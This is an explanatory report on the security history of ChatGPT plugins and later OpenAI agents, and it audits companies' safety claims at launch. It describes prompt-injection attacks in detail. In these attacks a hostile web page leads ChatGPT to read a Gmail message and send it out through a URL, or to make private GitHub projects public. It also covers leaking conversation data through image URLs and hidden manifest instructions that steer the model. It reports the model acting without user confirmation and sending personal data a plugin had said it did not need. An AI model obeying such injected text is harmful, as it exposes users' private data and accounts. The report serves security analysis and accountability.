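Before the launch, red-teamers inside and outside OpenAI found that, without safeguards, plugins could carry out sophisticated prompt injection, send fraudulent and spam emails, bypass safety restrictions or misuse the information they received. OpenAI said it had used these findings to restrict risky behaviour and to show users more clearly what plugins were doing. The findings were also one reason it opened access gradually. OpenAI did not publish how often the attacks worked, with or without the safeguards.

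| Tool | Main limit at launch | What users gave up |
|---|---|---|
| Web browser | Could only request pages, not submit forms | Booking, buying and posting |
| Code interpreter | Ran programs without internet access | Live data and online services |
| Third-party plugins | Twelve outside partners | Every other company's service |
| All of these | A waitlist, with a small group admitted first | For most users, any access at all |

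The browser could make GET requests, which ask a website for a page, but not POST requests, which programs commonly use to submit data such as a completed form. It could read about a flight but not buy a ticket. OpenAI said this limit reduced certain risks without eliminating them. A page could still contain hostile instructions, and the address in a GET request can carry information to whoever runs the site.

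OpenAI also kept the browser separate from the rest of its systems and relied on Bing's safe mode to filter problematic content. The browser did not open pages that site owners had marked off-limits to automated programs, and in those cases the user might see only a "click failed" message.

The code interpreter let ChatGPT write and run Python programs. Users could upload a spreadsheet, have ChatGPT analyse it and download the result. The programs ran in a sandbox with temporary storage and a cap on computing resources. The sandbox had no internet access, which prevented programs from attacking other computers or sending a user's spreadsheet to a stranger, but also from looking up current share prices. OpenAI acknowledged that this restriction made the tool less useful and called it "the right initial tradeoff".

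Third-party plugins had looser technical limits because their purpose was to connect ChatGPT to the outside world. The twelve partners included Expedia, Instacart, OpenTable, Slack and Zapier. Restricting the launch to established companies made a deliberately malicious plugin unlikely. However, ChatGPT could reach more than twelve services because Zapier connected to many other programs. These included Gmail, and OpenAI's red-teamers had warned about fraudulent email.

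The waitlist reduced the number of people a fault could affect, but not the harm to each of them. Paying subscribers were among the first to get access, which also gave people a reason to subscribe. Outsiders therefore cannot tell from the limited access how much money OpenAI gave up for safety.

Another protection was that OpenAI offered browsing, the code interpreter and third-party plugins as three separate experimental models. A model that read a hostile web page through OpenAI's browser could not call Zapier. OpenAI did not present this separation as a safeguard, and it was incomplete, because users could enable several third-party plugins in one conversation. Text from one plugin could then influence what ChatGPT did with another.

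### What OpenAI left to developers and users

OpenAI's documentation required developers to build a confirmation step for POST requests, so that users could approve an action before it happened. This safeguard therefore depended on the company that supplied the plugin, which could build the step badly by mistake or, if it was dishonest, have a reason to do so deliberately.

In a demonstration with Instacart, the grocery delivery company, ChatGPT found a recipe and put together an order for the ingredients, then sent the user to Instacart's site, where they could review the basket before paying. Sending a message has no checkout page, so protection there depended on the developer's confirmation step.

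OpenAI also published the code for a retrieval plugin, which let ChatGPT search a person's or organisation's own files, notes and emails. Developers ran it on their own computers. Because the plugin only looked things up, OpenAI considered privacy the main risk. It told developers to add only material they had permission to use and share, but could not easily check whether they did.

Users had to decide which plugins to trust, but they saw the description written for people and not the one written for the model, which ChatGPT used in part to choose its actions. OpenAI checked plugins before listing them in its store, but the plugins ran on their developers' servers. According to a discussion on the company's forum, *Plugin review status is causing lots of confusion*, developers could change that server code after approval, so OpenAI could not simply keep an approved copy in service while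 it reviewed a new version. Outside researchers soon began testing how well this division of responsibility worked.

### From a waitlist to closure

In March, OpenAI promised to expand access "as we learn more". Its dated notices record what it told customers it had learned before each expansion.

| Date | Step | Lesson in OpenAI's notice |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May 2023 | Starts opening browsing and plugins to all Plus subscribers | None |
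| 3 July 2023 | Suspends browsing | The browser could show a page's full text in ways OpenAI did not want |
| 6 July 2023 | Starts opening the code interpreter to all Plus subscribers | None |
| 27 September 2023 | Starts restoring browsing | None |
| 6 November 2023 | Introduces GPTs, custom versions of ChatGPT | None about plugins |
| 19 March 2024 | Stops new plugin conversations | Users and builders had taken up GPTs |

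OpenAI opened plugins to everyone on ChatGPT Plus, its subscription plan, 50 days after the launch. By then ChatGPT had more than 70 third-party plugins, according to Digital Trends' *These 2 new ChatGPT features are about to change everything* (2023). In its notice to subscribers, OpenAI explained how to turn the features on and warned that they might change, but did not mention what the trial had shown about prompt injection, fraudulent email or the other dangers it had named in March. The company may have learned a good deal privately, but subscribers deciding whether to connect their accounts could not tell from the notice whether any of those dangers had diminished.

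OpenAI's suspension of the popular browsing feature in July is the best example of the company learning from use. The browser was a beta, a test version offered to customers before OpenAI considered the product finished. Some people had found that if they asked for the full text of an article, the browser might supply it even when the publisher charged for access. Digital Trends (2023) reported that OpenAI switched the feature off while it worked on a fix, thanked subscribers for their help and said, "This is why we started with a beta".

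But OpenAI might have found this fault without a public trial. Search Engine Roundtable's *ChatGPT Shut Down Browse With Bing After Accessing Paywalled Content* (2023) reports that the head of Bing said Bing's chatbot already had a way to keep paid articles out of its answers, and offered to let OpenAI know. OpenAI's browser used Bing's search service, so the two companies were already working together. The fault also affected publishers, who had not agreed to take part in a test. OpenAI had extended browsing to its mobile app only 11 days before suspending it.

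OpenAI restored browsing after 86 days offline. In its notice, the company promised current information with direct links to sources, but did not describe how it had fixed the feature. Less than three weeks later, it took browsing out of beta.

Third-party plugins disappeared for reasons that seem to have had little to do with safety. Altman had said in an interview that they lacked product-market fit, meaning too few people wanted them in that form. Gizmodo reported the remark and said OpenAI had later asked the interview's publisher to take it down. In June 2023 Willison described using browsing and the code interpreter every day but not finding a third-party plugin to use regularly. Willison quoted another developer, Matt Rickard, who thought clicking through a website was often easier than steering a chatbot to the same result.

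Anyone could make a GPT without writing code, and in January 2024 OpenAI opened a store for them. OpenAI said GPTs could do everything plugins could and included many improvements users had requested, according to Techopedia's *The End of ChatGPT Plugins* (2024). People could continue existing plugin conversations until 9 April, just over a year after plugins launched. OpenAI said its plugin store had about 1,000 plugins. Gizmodo wrote that developers had built thousands, which may include plugins that never reached the store.

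If other users resembled Willison, OpenAI gave up less by restricting its own tools than the launch coverage suggested. People could get a lot from a browser that couldn't buy anything and an interpreter that couldn't go online, while third-party plugins, which carried more of the risk, turned out to be less useful. OpenAI could not have known this for certain in March, but a gradual release is a good way to find out what people use.

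### The argument over learning by release

In March 2023, OpenAI said the gradual rollout followed its policy of iterative deployment and would let it study how people used plugins and what safety problems arose. It gave a fuller argument in a 2025 statement, which thezvi quotes in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*. OpenAI had once expected artificial general intelligence to arrive in a sudden jump, and it had withheld an early model, GPT-2, over fears of misuse. It now expected a series of increasingly useful systems. On that view, developers learn how to make the next system safe by watching people use the current one, and society has time to adapt.

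Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety and a member of GPT-4's red team, objected soon after the plugin launch. He told Murgia that plugins could leave humans "out of the loop", and worried that a chatbot could publish someone's private information, get into their bank account or send the police to their home. He wanted much more robust safety evaluations before AI could act on the internet. The worry about private information was plausible because Zapier already linked ChatGPT to Gmail.

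Other red-teamers shared the concern about connecting GPT-4 to outside sources, although many thought OpenAI had assessed the model itself rigorously. OpenAI replied that it had tested plugins before launch and would update GPT-4 regularly as more people used it. Heather Frase of Georgetown University, one of the testers, argued that testing has to continue after release because systems behave differently once people use them in real conditions. Her argument partly supports OpenAI's position, but she also wanted a public register of incidents. Much of the disagreement was over how much OpenAI should find out before release and whether others would learn about failures afterwards.

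A small release usually reveals common faults but often misses rare ones. If a fault harms 1 user in 10,000, a trial with 1,000 users has about a 90% chance of ending without a single case. If the company takes that as a good sign and admits a million people, it should expect the fault to harm about 100 of them. A trial also reveals a fault only if somebody notices it. Users who asked for a paid article could see the whole text appear, but they might never find out that a plugin had passed on their private information.

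OpenAI's red-teamers had already found the main dangers of plugins, so the company did not need customers to discover them. Hendrycks had the better argument about those dangers. OpenAI could have tested its safeguards against each known attack and published the results before giving more people access. That would have taken time, but even a short table of results would have given some substance to its promise to expand "as we learn more."

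Real attackers do, however, teach a company things that its own testers may miss. OpenAI wrote in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, or deceiving people into doing something, more than simple commands to ignore earlier instructions. This helps engineers see that a filter for suspicious phrases will miss a plausible lie. But prompt injection is still unsolved. OpenAI called it an open challenge when discussing its Atlas browser, and The Decoder reported that the company expected it to require years of work.

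### The same choices in OpenAI's later agents

OpenAI revisited the actions it had withheld from the 2023 browser when it built agents, which carry out tasks in several steps. Operator, introduced in early 2025, could use websites on a person's behalf, but at first it was available only to subscribers paying $200 a month. BGR's *ChatGPT Deep Research Rolls Out To More Premium Plans* reported that OpenAI said it would expand access once it was confident in Operator's safety and usability at scale, and speculated that computing costs might also explain the restriction.

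In July 2025, OpenAI combined Operator with other tools in a product called ChatGPT agent. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025) describes several limits that closely resemble those of 2023. The agent's terminal, where it ran code, could make only GET requests, and only to download images and certain datasets with their associated information. OpenAI turned off the agent's memory to prevent attackers from tricking it into revealing what it remembered. The agent paused if the user stopped watching while it was logged into an email or bank account. OpenAI said it might revisit each of these limits.

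This time OpenAI built the confirmation step itself, by training the agent to ask before it bought something or sent an email. It also published test results, which it had not done for plugins:

| Test of the model's behaviour | ChatGPT agent | Operator (o3 version) |
|---|---|---|
| Asked before taking a relevant action | 91% | 92.1% |
| Ignored irrelevant instructions on web pages, in the visual browser | 95% | 89% |
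| Resisted attacks that required it to go and fetch private data | 67% | 75% |
| Refused high-stakes financial tasks, such as account transfers | 89% | 98% |

The new agent was better than its predecessor at ignoring stray instructions but worse at protecting private data and at refusing risky financial tasks. About a third of the data-fetching attacks succeeded against the model. OpenAI pointed out that it ran its prompt-injection tests without its other defences, such as filters and monitoring, so attacks should succeed less often against the full product. It also said that the 91% figure was an underestimate and that the agent had asked for confirmation in every test involving a financial transaction. Readers had far more information with which to judge the decision to launch than plugin users had in 2023.

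Attacks through outside content were still a problem a year later. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed against about 0.05% of automated attacks that arrived directly in the chat in OpenAI's tests, but it failed more often against those that came through tools and external material.

OpenAI went further on 29 September 2026 with Dots, agents that keep working after the user leaves and look for useful things to do without a new request. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just launched Dots*, a Dot doing research on its own initiative can read connected apps but cannot change anything in them or send messages. For other work, users can decide which actions it may take alone, which need their approval and which it may never take. An automatic reviewer checks actions that could affect an account or share information.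 Users must always do some sensitive jobs themselves, such as changing a password.

OpenAI first offered Dots on its more expensive plans and excluded Pro subscribers in the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. Tom's Guide found this caution understandable given the safety risks, but noted that agents working around the clock may also be expensive to run. Meta already had a competing agent, Muse.

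On 19 November, OpenAI began testing its Dots personal agents with a small number of subscribers on the $20 Plus plan. Engadget's *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (2026) reported that Thibault Sottiaux, OpenAI's ChatGPT engineering lead, said feedback on how well the agents took the initiative had become much more positive. Thirteen days later, OpenAI began opening Dots to all Plus subscribers and to the European countries it had left out. It also added a view that lets users see what their Dot is doing and stop it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI brings its Dots personal agents to users*.

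dpa-AFX's *OpenAI Expands Dots AI To ChatGPT Plus With New Automation* (2026) reported that Dots can now connect to more than 10,000 plugins and services. These include Slack, OpenTable and Instacart, three of the twelve partners from 2023. Dots can also use saved passwords to sign in to websites, and American subscribers can let them shop through a digital wallet. OpenAI says the user approves every purchase, according to ANI's *OpenAI Expands Global Reach of AI Agents Dots to ChatGPT Subscribers*. OpenAI took 64 days to open Dots to all Plus subscribers, two weeks longer than it had taken with plugins. By then, ChatGPT had more than 100 million paying subscribers.

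## What outside researchers found in ChatGPT plugins

When OpenAI launched plugins in March 2023, it listed the attacks it was worried about but did not report how often its safeguards stopped them. Outside researchers began to investigate this using ordinary ChatGPT accounts and the manifests that plugin developers had to supply. Their best-known result appeared a week after OpenAI started opening plugins to all Plus subscribers.

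### The stolen email

On 19 May 2023, Willison (2023) described a demonstration by the security researcher Johann Rehberger as the first working attack on ChatGPT plugins that Willison had seen steal private data. *ChatGPT Plugin Exploit Explained*, a post on Rehberger's blog Embrace The Red, describes how the attack worked.

Rehberger's demonstration combined two third-party plugins. WebPilot fetched web pages for ChatGPT to read, and Zapier could read the user's Gmail once the user had given it permission. The user asked ChatGPT to visit a page where Rehberger had placed hostile instructions. ChatGPT followed them, using Zapier to fetch the latest email, summarising it, and then using WebPilot to open a web address containing the summary. The attacker controlled the server at that address and so received the summary.

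Security researchers call this a confused deputy problem, in which an attacker tricks a program into using a permission the attacker doesn't have. Here the deputy was ChatGPT, which had access to the mailbox that Rehberger's web page lacked. Anyone who can add text to a page could plant such instructions, even without owning the page.

Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT Plugins Open Security Holes From PDFs, Websites and More* reproduced the central step. Its reporter added a request for flights from Seattle to Hawaii to a copy of an article and asked ChatGPT to summarise the page. ChatGPT summarised it correctly, then started the Expedia plugin without asking and offered three flights, but did not book one. The reporter said such attacks might work only half the time or less, but that even a 10% success rate would be enough for a thief who targeted many people.

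OpenAI's launch limits stopped users from running its own browser together with Zapier, but WebPilot did much the same job and counted as a third-party plugin, so users could combine it with Zapier. OpenAI also required a confirmation step for POST requests. This did not help, because reading an email and opening a web address can together steal private information without changing anything in the user's account.

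Zapier promptly fixed its side of the problem by requiring users to confirm each action while logged in to Zapier. The login matters because an attacker who controls the conversation could also tell ChatGPT to click a confirmation link in the chat.

The fix made the plugin slower to use. In *How to avoid Cross Plugin Request Forgery*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, Saif asked how to protect a plugin that handled email and complained that approving every request on Zapier's website made the experience worse. Other developers replied that nobody knew an easy solution. Companies competing in the plugin store therefore each had to choose between a safer product and a more convenient one.

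### "Chat with Code" and the confirmation rule

OpenAI then published a rule that it would reject plugins from its store if they took actions without requiring the user's confirmation. In Embrace The Red's *Plugin Vulnerabilities*, Rehberger examined whether OpenAI was enforcing the rule. Of the 445 approved plugins in the store at the time, 51 used OAuth, a standard way for a user to give one service access to an account on another, so they could probably act in the user's name.

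Rehberger tried a few of the 51 plugins and found more that a hostile web page could control. The post does not give the number tried, so it can't be used to estimate what share of the store was vulnerable. The most alarming example was Chat with Code, which connected ChatGPT to GitHub, a site where programmers keep their code. Rehberger showed that a web page could make ChatGPT switch all of a user's private projects to public.

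OpenAI did not remove the plugin when this was published. According to Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Removes the "Chat with Code" Plugin From Store*, a Reddit user later complained that ChatGPT had posted an issue, a kind of public note about a project, on GitHub without being asked. The user had Chat with Code and a link-reading plugin switched on. This seems to have been an accident rather than an attack. The complaint reached the front page of Hacker News, a popular technology forum, and a few hours later OpenAI removed Chat with Code because it did not require user confirmation.

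OpenAI was able to enforce its rule within hours, but it had either approved a plugin that broke the rule or introduced the rule without rechecking the plugins already in the store. A reviewer can check for a confirmation step in a few minutes, and doing so needs no advance in AI research. Rehberger said other plugins remained vulnerable after the removal.

Rehberger had also contacted OpenAI about similar problems at least four times over several months, with little response. The blog does not reproduce those messages, so it is unclear whether any of them named Chat with Code. Some plugin developers did not reply to emails either, and Rehberger concluded that the store was growing too fast for warning developers one at a time to be workable.

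### A study of 268 plugins

Rehberger looked for plugins that could do the most damage. In the summer of 2023, the academics Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner took a broader approach. *LLM Platform Security* (2023) examined the 268 plugins that were in OpenAI's store on 6 June, along with a few later ones.

The researchers used threat modelling, which involves listing what everyone connected with a system can do and working out how each could harm the others. They considered attacks between plugins and users, between plugins and ChatGPT, and between one plugin and another. They did not assume that OpenAI was trustworthy, so their list of attacks includes ways the company could take data from plugin developers.

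The researchers then downloaded each plugin's manifest and API specification and read them by hand. If a plugin looked capable of one of the attacks, they installed it and tried the suspicious function. They revised the list of attacks when they found a new kind or learned that one they had imagined was impossible. They finished on 31 July.

The researchers' final list had 16 goals that an attacker might pursue. For 12 of these, they found at least one plugin with the necessary capability. The table shows the seven most important.

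| Attacker's goal | Plugins capable of it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulate users | 37 | A travel plugin could hide the cheapest flights (hypothetical) |
| Collect users' data | 35 | PDF Exporter received the text of conversations, including a password |
| Take over an account on another service | 27 | Two plugins called Upskillr had the same code but different owners |
| Capture all requests on a topic | 14 | Expedia's plugin claimed every travel question |
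| Capture requests meant for another service | 12 | Lexi Shopper received requests about Amazon |
| Control the ChatGPT session | 6 | AMZPRO made ChatGPT answer only in English |
| Take over the user's computer | 2 | ChatSSHPlug required a server password or private key |

The counts may overlap, and they measure what plugins could do, not whether anyone meant harm. PDF Exporter had to receive the text of conversations to turn them into documents. The password gave users a reason to be careful, but it was not evidence that the developer wanted it. The second Upskillr did not respond when the researchers tried it, and they could not tell whether its owner meant harm.

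AMZPRO is the clearest example of how one plugin could affect a whole conversation. The plugin helped people write product descriptions for Amazon, and its manifest included an instruction to reply in English. When the researchers switched it on but didn't use it, then wrote to ChatGPT in Urdu, ChatGPT answered in English for the rest of the session. That instruction is only a nuisance, but a hostile developer could have put a worse one in a manifest.

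Even an established partner could write instructions that favoured its own sales. Expedia was one of the twelve companies OpenAI had chosen for the launch. In a description that users did not see, it told ChatGPT to always use Expedia for any travel question. When the researchers installed Expedia's plugin alongside those of two competitors, Trip.com and Klook, and asked about travel, ChatGPT used Expedia without asking which they preferred.

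Instructions meant to protect users were less dependable. A plugin called Magic included an instruction to ChatGPT that the plugin did not need personal information such as names. When the researchers asked ChatGPT to arrange a trip, it sent the plugin a name, email address, date of birth and health problems that they had mentioned earlier in the conversation.

### OpenAI's review and its reply

Iqbal and colleagues called OpenAI's review process "frail". Their best evidence is a set of plugins in the official store that appeared to break OpenAI's published rules. PlaylistAI charged money and AI Agents included instructions to ChatGPT in its responses, both of which OpenAI prohibited. The edX plugin's description used the words "ChatGPT" and "plugin", which the rules also banned. A simple text search would have caught this wording, so although it didn't endanger users, it suggests that harder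 checks were also incomplete.

*LLM Platform Security* says, in both its preprint and its peer-reviewed version (Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner, 2024), that OpenAI had assigned a single person to review every plugin. This claim rests on a social media post from the account of Logan Kilpatrick, an OpenAI employee, about having to personally test hundreds of plugins. The post may have been a joke or an exaggeration. But the store had grown from just over 70 plugins on 12 May to 268 on 6 June, about eight more every day, and one reviewer could not have examined them all very closely.

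The researchers chose not to test the review process directly by submitting a harmful plugin, because they might have hurt users by accident. They also carried out no attacks, so their study shows that plugins could be abused, but not that anyone abused them. Many of the risks could have come from bugs or careless design.

Before publishing, the researchers sent their findings to OpenAI. The company thanked them but said the issues posed no security risk to the platform. This may have been true in the narrow sense that none of the issues let an attacker into OpenAI's own systems. The researchers replied that users and plugin developers were also at risk. OpenAI referred them to a different channel for faults in the model itself, such as made-up answers, and they reported those there too. At least one plugin developer told the researchers that it had already asked OpenAI to fix a problem only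 OpenAI could fix, and that OpenAI had not done so.

Iqbal and colleagues suggested that OpenAI had perhaps not thought systematically about attacks when it designed plugins. But OpenAI said in its launch announcement that red-teaming had found several of the same dangers, so it seems more likely that the company knew about the main risks and accepted more of them than the researchers would have. The researchers recommended that OpenAI host the plugins' code itself, give each plugin limited permissions, and keep plugins separate unless there was a defined reason for them to share information. Each change would have made plugins safer but also harder to build or less useful together.

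### An image leak that lasted eight months

Rehberger had reported another flaw on 9 April 2023, before the email demonstration. ChatGPT could display images from any website. An attacker could use prompt injection to make ChatGPT add part of the conversation to the address of an image on the attacker's site, and fetching the image would then send that text to the attacker. Another researcher, Roman Samoilenko, had found the same problem in late March.

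OpenAI told Rehberger that displaying images in this way was a feature and it planned no changes. OpenAI began opening plugins to all Plus subscribers 33 days after his first report, which greatly increased the number of people a hostile web page could reach. The leak did not always work. When a Tom's Hardware reporter tried it with plugins and with OpenAI's browser, ChatGPT refused and replied that inserting the image was unsafe.

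The flaw was still there in December, when Rehberger used it to take conversation details from a volunteer. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Begins Tackling ChatGPT Data Leak Vulnerability* reports that OpenAI introduced a partial fix the next day. ChatGPT's website began checking whether an image address was safe before displaying the image. Rehberger could still leak a few letters at a time, and the iPhone app did not yet have the check. Willison welcomed the fix but thought it odd that OpenAI had not simply blocked images from outside sites.

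More than eight months passed between the first report and the partial fix. In that time OpenAI also introduced GPTs, which gave attackers another route to the same leak. This case is the strongest evidence that the company knowingly tolerated a specific flaw, because it had received the report and replied. Its reason is less clear, but it may have thought that attacks were unlikely, or that blocking images would spoil the product for everyone else.

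### Flaws in the login process

The last major findings came from Salt Labs, the research arm of Salt Security, which sells protection for APIs. *Security Flaws within ChatGPT Ecosystem Allowed Access to Accounts On Third-Party Websites* (Carmel, 2024) describes three flaws in how plugins connected to users' accounts. Unlike prompt injection, these flaws did not involve how a language model reads text.

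OpenAI was responsible for one of the flaws. When someone installed a plugin that needed a login, the plugin's website sent ChatGPT a code to complete the connection. ChatGPT did not properly check that the user had started the installation, so an attacker could send a link that installed the attacker's plugin as soon as the victim clicked it. That plugin might then receive the victim's messages. OpenAI had included the standard protection, a value that ties the code to the person who requested it, but attackers could guess the value because it wasn't random.

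A more dangerous flaw was in software from a company called PluginLab, which developers had used to build dozens of plugins. PluginLab's system gave out login codes without checking who was asking for them. An attacker who had only a victim's email address could take over the victim's account on a plugin called AskTheCode and read their private GitHub projects, without the victim clicking anything.

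The remaining flaw affected several plugins, including one from Kesem AI. These plugins did not check where they sent a login code, so a misleading link could direct it to an attacker.

Salt Labs found the flaw in ChatGPT on 25 June 2023 and reported it to OpenAI on 10 July. It found and reported the PluginLab and Kesem AI flaws in September. All three companies had fixed the flaws by 27 February 2024, at most 232 days after Salt's report to OpenAI. Salt published the research on 13 March, six days before OpenAI stopped new plugin conversations.

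OpenAI may have taken much less time to fix ChatGPT. Salt Security (2024) said the companies fixed everything quickly, while SecurityWeek reported only that the patches came in the months after the discovery. No published timeline gives the date of OpenAI's fix.

Salt found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaws. Its head of research, Yaniv Balmas, called exploitation "very theoretical" at that point but expected attackers to catch up, according to TechTarget's *Researchers warn devs of vulnerabilities in ChatGPT plugins*. Daniel Kennedy, an analyst at 451 Research, told TechTarget that every new technology goes through a period in which old tricks work on it again.

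Kennedy's point makes the mistakes less surprising but harder to excuse, because engineers already knew how to prevent them. Carmel thought OpenAI had learned from the experience. GPTs warned users every time before sending data to another company, and Carmel considered them a major improvement on plugins. Salt had found flaws in GPTs too, though, and Balmas said GPTs were better protected but "definitely not hermetic".

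### OpenAI's launch claims against the evidence

The table compares six claims from OpenAI's announcement of plugins with what outside researchers later found.

| Claim in March 2023 | Later evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Safety was a core principle of the design | Flaws do not reveal how OpenAI ranked its priorities | Cannot be checked |
| Plugins would take safe, limited actions at a user's explicit request | A web page made ChatGPT read and send out an email; Chat with Code posted on GitHub by accident | Failed |
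| Red-teaming had revealed prompt injection and other dangers | OpenAI named them two months before Rehberger's email demonstration | Held |
| Safeguards would restrict risky behaviour | OpenAI required confirmation but left a plugin without it in the store | Partly held |
| Limiting the browser to GET requests would reduce some risks, not all | The researchers did not report making OpenAI's browser submit a form; WebPilot showed that opening an address can leak data | Held |
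| OpenAI would expand access gradually and learn from use | Public use exposed faults, but OpenAI left the image leak open for eight months | Partly held |

Rehberger stole the email through WebPilot, so the demonstration provides little evidence about how well OpenAI's own browser would have resisted the same attack. The claim that failed matters most to users, because people who connect an email account to an assistant expect it to act only when they ask.

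### Was commercial pressure to blame?

The findings prove that OpenAI knew of a serious risk before launch and did not fully contain it afterwards, but not that competition or revenue led it to launch too early. Nobody had a complete defence against prompt injection in 2023, so a company with no rivals would also have had to choose between releasing an imperfect product and withholding it indefinitely.

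The findings also offer some support for gradual release. Rehberger discovered the email attack because OpenAI had let people use plugins, and Zapier fixed its part before anyone reported a real theft. None of the researchers found a confirmed victim. If OpenAI judged in April 2023 that attacks would be rare for a while, the public evidence is consistent with that judgment, though such thefts can leave little trace.

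But the lack of a complete defence explains only some of the failures. OpenAI could have stopped one plugin from calling another without the user's approval, as Rehberger recommended. It could also have removed plugins that broke its confirmation rule and made a login value random. These measures would have taken staff time or made the product less convenient, but none needed a scientific breakthrough. Gradual release also works only if the company acts on what people report, and several researchers reported problems to OpenAI with little visible effect.

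Commercial pressure is one plausible reason for the flaws. A store with hundreds of plugins is more attractive than one with fifty, and a confirmation step makes the product feel less like an assistant. However, OpenAI may instead have had too few security staff, made ordinary engineering mistakes, or underestimated the danger. Someone outside the company would see the same flaws in every case.

OpenAI's internal records, especially of discussions before the launch and before the expansion of 12 May, could help distinguish between these explanations. If engineers proposed blocking calls between plugins and managers refused because it would delay the launch or reduce use, that would be direct evidence of commercial pressure. If engineers tried it and found that it broke most legitimate uses, that would point more towards a technical limit. If nobody suggested it, the problem would be an oversight.

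The red team's results would show how often each attack worked with the safeguards on, and therefore how much risk the people who approved the launch thought they were taking. The file on Rehberger's report of 9 April would show who decided that the image leak was a feature and whether they considered its effect on plugin users. Requests for more plugin reviewers and the replies to them would help explain why Chat with Code stayed in the store. OpenAI's logs of which plugins ChatGPT called, and in what order, might show whether anyone outside a demonstration lost an email this way.

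## What outsiders can check from public records

Anyone can compare what a company says about a launch with what it publishes and does, though few outsiders will ever see internal records such as OpenAI's on plugins. Most of the work is saving documents and writing down dates. A journalist can start on launch day, and a business customer can make the comparison before signing a contract.

### A procedure for any launch

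| Step | Where to look | What it can establish | Innocent explanation to rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| List the safety claims made on launch day | Announcement, launch video, system card, executives' posts | What the company promised and what it left out | The company covered the subject in another document |
| Date the evaluators' access, the launch, the system card and rivals' launches | Release notes, evaluators' reports, news archives | The order of events and the days between them | A conference or a government set the date |
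| Find which version the testers had | The card's account of its methods, evaluators' reports | Whether the results apply to the product on sale | The company repeated the important tests after its last changes |
| Compare versions of the safety framework | Company change logs, the Internet Archive | Whether a rule changed shortly before a launch it affected | A new law required the change, or it only clarified the wording |
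| Note who got access and the default settings | Price lists, help pages, release notes | Roughly how many people a fault could reach | The company was short of computing power |
| Record later faults and the time taken to fix them | Researchers' blogs, incident reports, company notices | How long a known fault stayed open | A quick fix would have broken something else |

Companies change their documents after a launch, so saving a copy of each one on the first day lets outsiders see what changed. The *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) from xAI, which now also trades as SpaceXAI, is dated 12 August. Five days later, the company corrected the results of four tests, including one on honesty and one on self-harm. Its change log listed the corrections but not the old figures, so only someone who had kept the first version could tell how large the errors were. The company also posted two versions of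 its *Grok 4.5 Model Card* at different web addresses.

The date printed on a document is usually the date of its last change, and readers may have seen an earlier version. The Internet Archive keeps dated copies of web pages, which can help show when earlier versions were online. A claim that a document is missing should also give a date, as in "the company had published no system card by 9 April", so that anyone can check it and it stays accurate if the company publishes one later.

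It is easy to read too much into rivals' launch dates. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to the public on 9 July 2026, and *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) covered it alongside new models from SpaceXAI and Meta. OpenAI had first limited the model to trusted partners at the request of the US government, which wanted time to assess what it could do. Officials therefore had some influence on the release date, so it can't be attributed to competition alone.

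### Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and said it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins". The claim matters because Google had agreed at the White House in July 2023 to publish a report on every major public release more powerful than the existing state of the art. Each report was to cover safety evaluations, the model's limitations and the results of adversarial testing. Nolan and Kahn (2025) noted in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report* that Google made similar promises to the G7 countries in October 2023 and at a summit in Seoul in May 2024.

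Google released the model without such a report. On 2 April, eight days after the launch, a spokesperson told *Fortune* that Google had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". Google considered the release "experimental" and planned to publish its model card later, according to TechCrunch's *Google is shipping Gemini models faster than its AI safety reports* (2025).

Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated 16 April, 22 days after the model's launch. OpenAI released its o3 model and a safety report together on 16 April. Google's card was six pages long, and the company promised a detailed technical report once the 2.5 models were generally available. That report appeared in late June, about three months after the public first got access to the model.

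Kevin Bankston of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a think tank, called the April card "meager" because it lacked results such as those from red-teaming. He said the delay might mean that Google had not finished its tests before the launch, or that it had a policy of withholding the results until every Google user had the model (Kahn and Nolan, 2025, *Google released safety risks report of Gemini 2.5 Pro*). Google denied that it had broken its commitments.

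The public record does not show which explanation is right, though Google's statement of 2 April, if accurate, favours the second. Bankston had earlier argued that companies which miss such basic commitments are clearly releasing models too quickly. But a late report is only weak evidence of unfinished testing, because lawyers and editors can hold up a document for weeks after the engineers have finished. The record does show that Google gave priority to its benchmark results, which were ready on launch day.

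The "experimental" label is a better defence against the charge that Google broke a promise than against the charge that it exposed people to an undocumented model. By mid-April, people could use the preview through two Google services, with some limits, and Google was making it widely available to American college students.

Outsiders waited even longer to learn whether anyone outside Google had tested the model. In April Google did not answer when *Fortune* asked whether the British or American government institutes had examined it. That summer 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter accusing Google of a breach of trust. On 29 August, 157 days after the launch, Google said that the UK's AI Security Institute and other outside testers had checked Gemini 2.5, as Nolan (2025) reported in *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*. Google gave no dates, so outsiders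 still could not tell whether the institute had tested the model before the public got it.

The lawmakers asked Google to treat a model as deployed as soon as the public can use it, to publish safety reports on a fixed timetable, and to name its outside testers and the dates of their tests. If Google did all this, an outsider could complete most of the timeline in an afternoon.

### Grok 4

Elon Musk's xAI released Grok 4 on 9 July 2025, according to Microsoft's catalogue page for the model, *Grok 4*. Anyone could use it for $30 a month, or pay by usage to build it into other software. Musk called it "better than Ph.D. level". According to Axios' *xAI debuts Grok 4, "smartest AI in the world"* (2025), nobody mentioned during the hour-long demonstration that an earlier Grok had made antisemitic statements and called itself "MechaHitler" the day before.

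xAI published no system card. Futurism's *Ring The Alarm* reported that Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist then working on safety at OpenAI, called the company's conduct "completely irresponsible" and complained that there was no information about any safety tests. Barak had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor. Samuel Marks of Anthropic, another competitor, called the omission "reckless". Their employers stood to gain from the criticism, but anyone could confirm that the card was missing.

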